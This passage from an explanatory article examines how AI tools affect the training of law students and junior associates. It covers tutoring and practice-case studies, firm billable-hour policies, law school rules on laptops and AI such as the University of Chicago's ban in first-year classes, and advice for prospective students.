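AI may also explain rules well. In a Stanford study, professors from 14 law schools wrote 40 questions of the kind first-year students ask about contract law and answered them, as did two of Google's AI products. When the professors compared answers without knowing who had written them, they picked the AI's as more helpful to students 75% of the time, according to Reuters' *AI “beats” law professors in Stanford tutoring study*. This is strong evidence that the AI's explanations were good, but the study didn't test whether students learned more from them.

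AI can also run practice cases. *AI Cosmos* (2026), from a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tested a system in which students work through legal scenarios with several AI characters, such as a mentor. The team randomly assigned 131 students preparing for the bar exam to use either this system, an ordinary chatbot, or a chatbot told to act as a teacher. All three used the same language model. Among the 111 students in the analysis, scores out of 100 rose by 22.8 points with the scenario system, 18.5 with the teacher chatbot and 15.7 with the ordinary chatbot.

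The scenarios' advantage over the ordinary chatbot was statistically significant, but their advantage over the AI teacher wasn't. The scenarios did better mainly on multiple-choice questions. On written answers, which are closer to an associate's work, the three groups improved about equally. The team tested 54 of the students again four weeks later, and by then the differences were too small to rule out chance. The developers ran the trial themselves. Every group used AI, so the trial can't show whether students would have learned more from a book or a human teacher.

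AI may also help young lawyers by letting them meet clients earlier. If a review takes half a day, an associate has time to join the call where the client explains why the work matters. Schwarcz expects junior lawyers to do better in such meetings because AI will help them understand the law better beforehand. However, no experiment seems to have tested whether associates who meet clients sooner become better lawyers, and many clients may not want to pay for a beginner to listen.

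### What law firms have tried

Firms commonly judge associates by their billable hours, so training competes with the work that earns their bonuses. Some firms now count some training toward billable-hour targets. In 2025, Ropes & Gray, a large law firm, began letting first-year associates meet about a fifth of their 1,900-hour annual target by learning to use AI. At $600 an hour, those 380 hours could have brought in $228,000. The firm gives up less if AI has already reduced the work first-year associates can bill. The policy could give associates time to train, but learning to use AI tools doesn't necessarily teach them enough law to check the tools' work.

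Firms have long had associates practice on mock depositions and negotiations, where a mistake harms no client. AI makes this cheaper because it can play the witness or the other side's lawyer. A firm could also have an associate redo an old statute review by hand and compare the result with the firm's answer and the AI's. That would replace some of the lost practice, though no client would pay for it.

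Some lawyers are becoming legal engineers, a new job that involves turning legal work into instructions and procedures that AI systems can follow. *The rise of the legal engineer* (Krajelis, 2026) reports that 46 lawyers left the 200 highest-earning American firms for AI companies in the first half of 2026, and 15 of them became legal engineers. Both numbers are small compared with the more than 7,000 beginners those firms hire each year. The job also seems to suit experienced lawyers better, because new graduates know much less about the legal work they would have to translate. Jana Elmore, the article's main example, had practiced for a decade before joining the AI company Legora.

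### What law schools are doing

*UChicago Law Unveils AI Strategy Statement* (2026) describes one of the most detailed plans, which the University of Chicago Law School published in July 2026. For the 2026–27 school year, the school bans laptops, tablets and phones in all core first-year classes, with exceptions for disabilities, designated note-takers and some class activities. Students take the exams in class, without the internet or electronic files. William Hubbard, who chairs the school's AI committee, told the Financial Times that "the whole point is to do things the hard way," according to TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools Tell Students to Put AI Away* (2026).

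In the University of Chicago Law School's first-year research and writing course, students write without AI throughout the year, but also use it for research, revision and preparing oral arguments. Instructors go over both the writing and the use of AI with them. Later, students who write a long research paper must answer a professor's questions about it in person. In the school's clinics, where students represent clients under supervision, the school wants them to work both with and without AI.

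This fits the experiments fairly well. Students do the work themselves at first, when they are least able to judge an AI's answer, and later use AI under supervision. But the experiments don't directly support banning laptops, and a student can still ask AI to summarize the reading the night before class.

Policies at other schools vary. The dean at the University of Texas recommended limiting screens in class to prevent "cognitive de-skilling," according to TaxProf Blog's *Chicago Law Bans Laptops in 1L Classes to Address AI* (2026). Toronto leaves the choice to each instructor. In May 2026 Berkeley adopted a policy that forbids students to use AI even to brainstorm or suggest a paper's structure. Main (2026), in *Can law schools learn from computer science programs*, argues that such rules leave graduates unready for practice. Main prefers the approach of computer science courses at Indiana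 University, where students use AI but their grades depend on explaining their reasoning. Chicago's oral discussion of research papers tests a similar ability.

There are no published results for any of these policies yet. Chicago's will be hard to evaluate because the ban covers every first-year section, so the school has no current class with laptops for comparison. The school calls the plan a pilot and says it will review it. A semester-long study at UMass Amherst compared two sections of one course. Permission to use AI made students more engaged but didn't raise their scores on paper exams, though the sample was small.

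Researchers have evaluated a few narrower measures. Besides the Minnesota and Tsinghua trials, *Training for Technology* (Chen and Bao, 2026) reports a randomized study of whether training helps law students use AI productively on an exam, with 164 participants. Schools and firms that teach AI skills need to know this, but whether students can still do the work without AI is a separate question.

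### What "nimble" could mean for a new student

Roberts said future lawyers would need to be nimble, but he doesn't seem to have explained what he meant. Someone choosing a law school now would probably start in 2027 and graduate in 2030. If large firms keep to their recent schedule, they would make most of their offers to that class in spring 2028, based on first-year grades. At a school with offline exams, those grades depend on what a student can do without AI. So for an applicant who wants to work at a large firm, being nimble starts with learning to read and write about law unaided.

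After that, the safest habit is to attempt a problem before asking AI to explain what went wrong. Students should also test themselves regularly without AI, since good results with it can hide how little they have learned. Learning one product thoroughly is probably less useful, because the product may be obsolete by 2030.

Applicants already weigh schools' AI policies differently. Among the new students quoted by University of Chicago Law School (2026), Maya Vibhakar welcomes the laptop ban because she saw AI become a crutch in college. Madison Van Doren says a deciding factor for her was being able to keep building her own AI tools. There are no results from any of these policies, so paying much more for one school's approach would be hard to justify. Paying more for a place in a clinic is easier to justify, because students there handle real clients' problems while someone experienced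 checks their work.

Graduates can also ask a firm what its first-year associates do now and who reads their work. A firm that can describe the cases they work on and the feedback they get is probably a better place to learn than one that only lists its AI tools. Being nimble can help a graduate compete for such a job, but it won't create more jobs for the larger classes now in law school.
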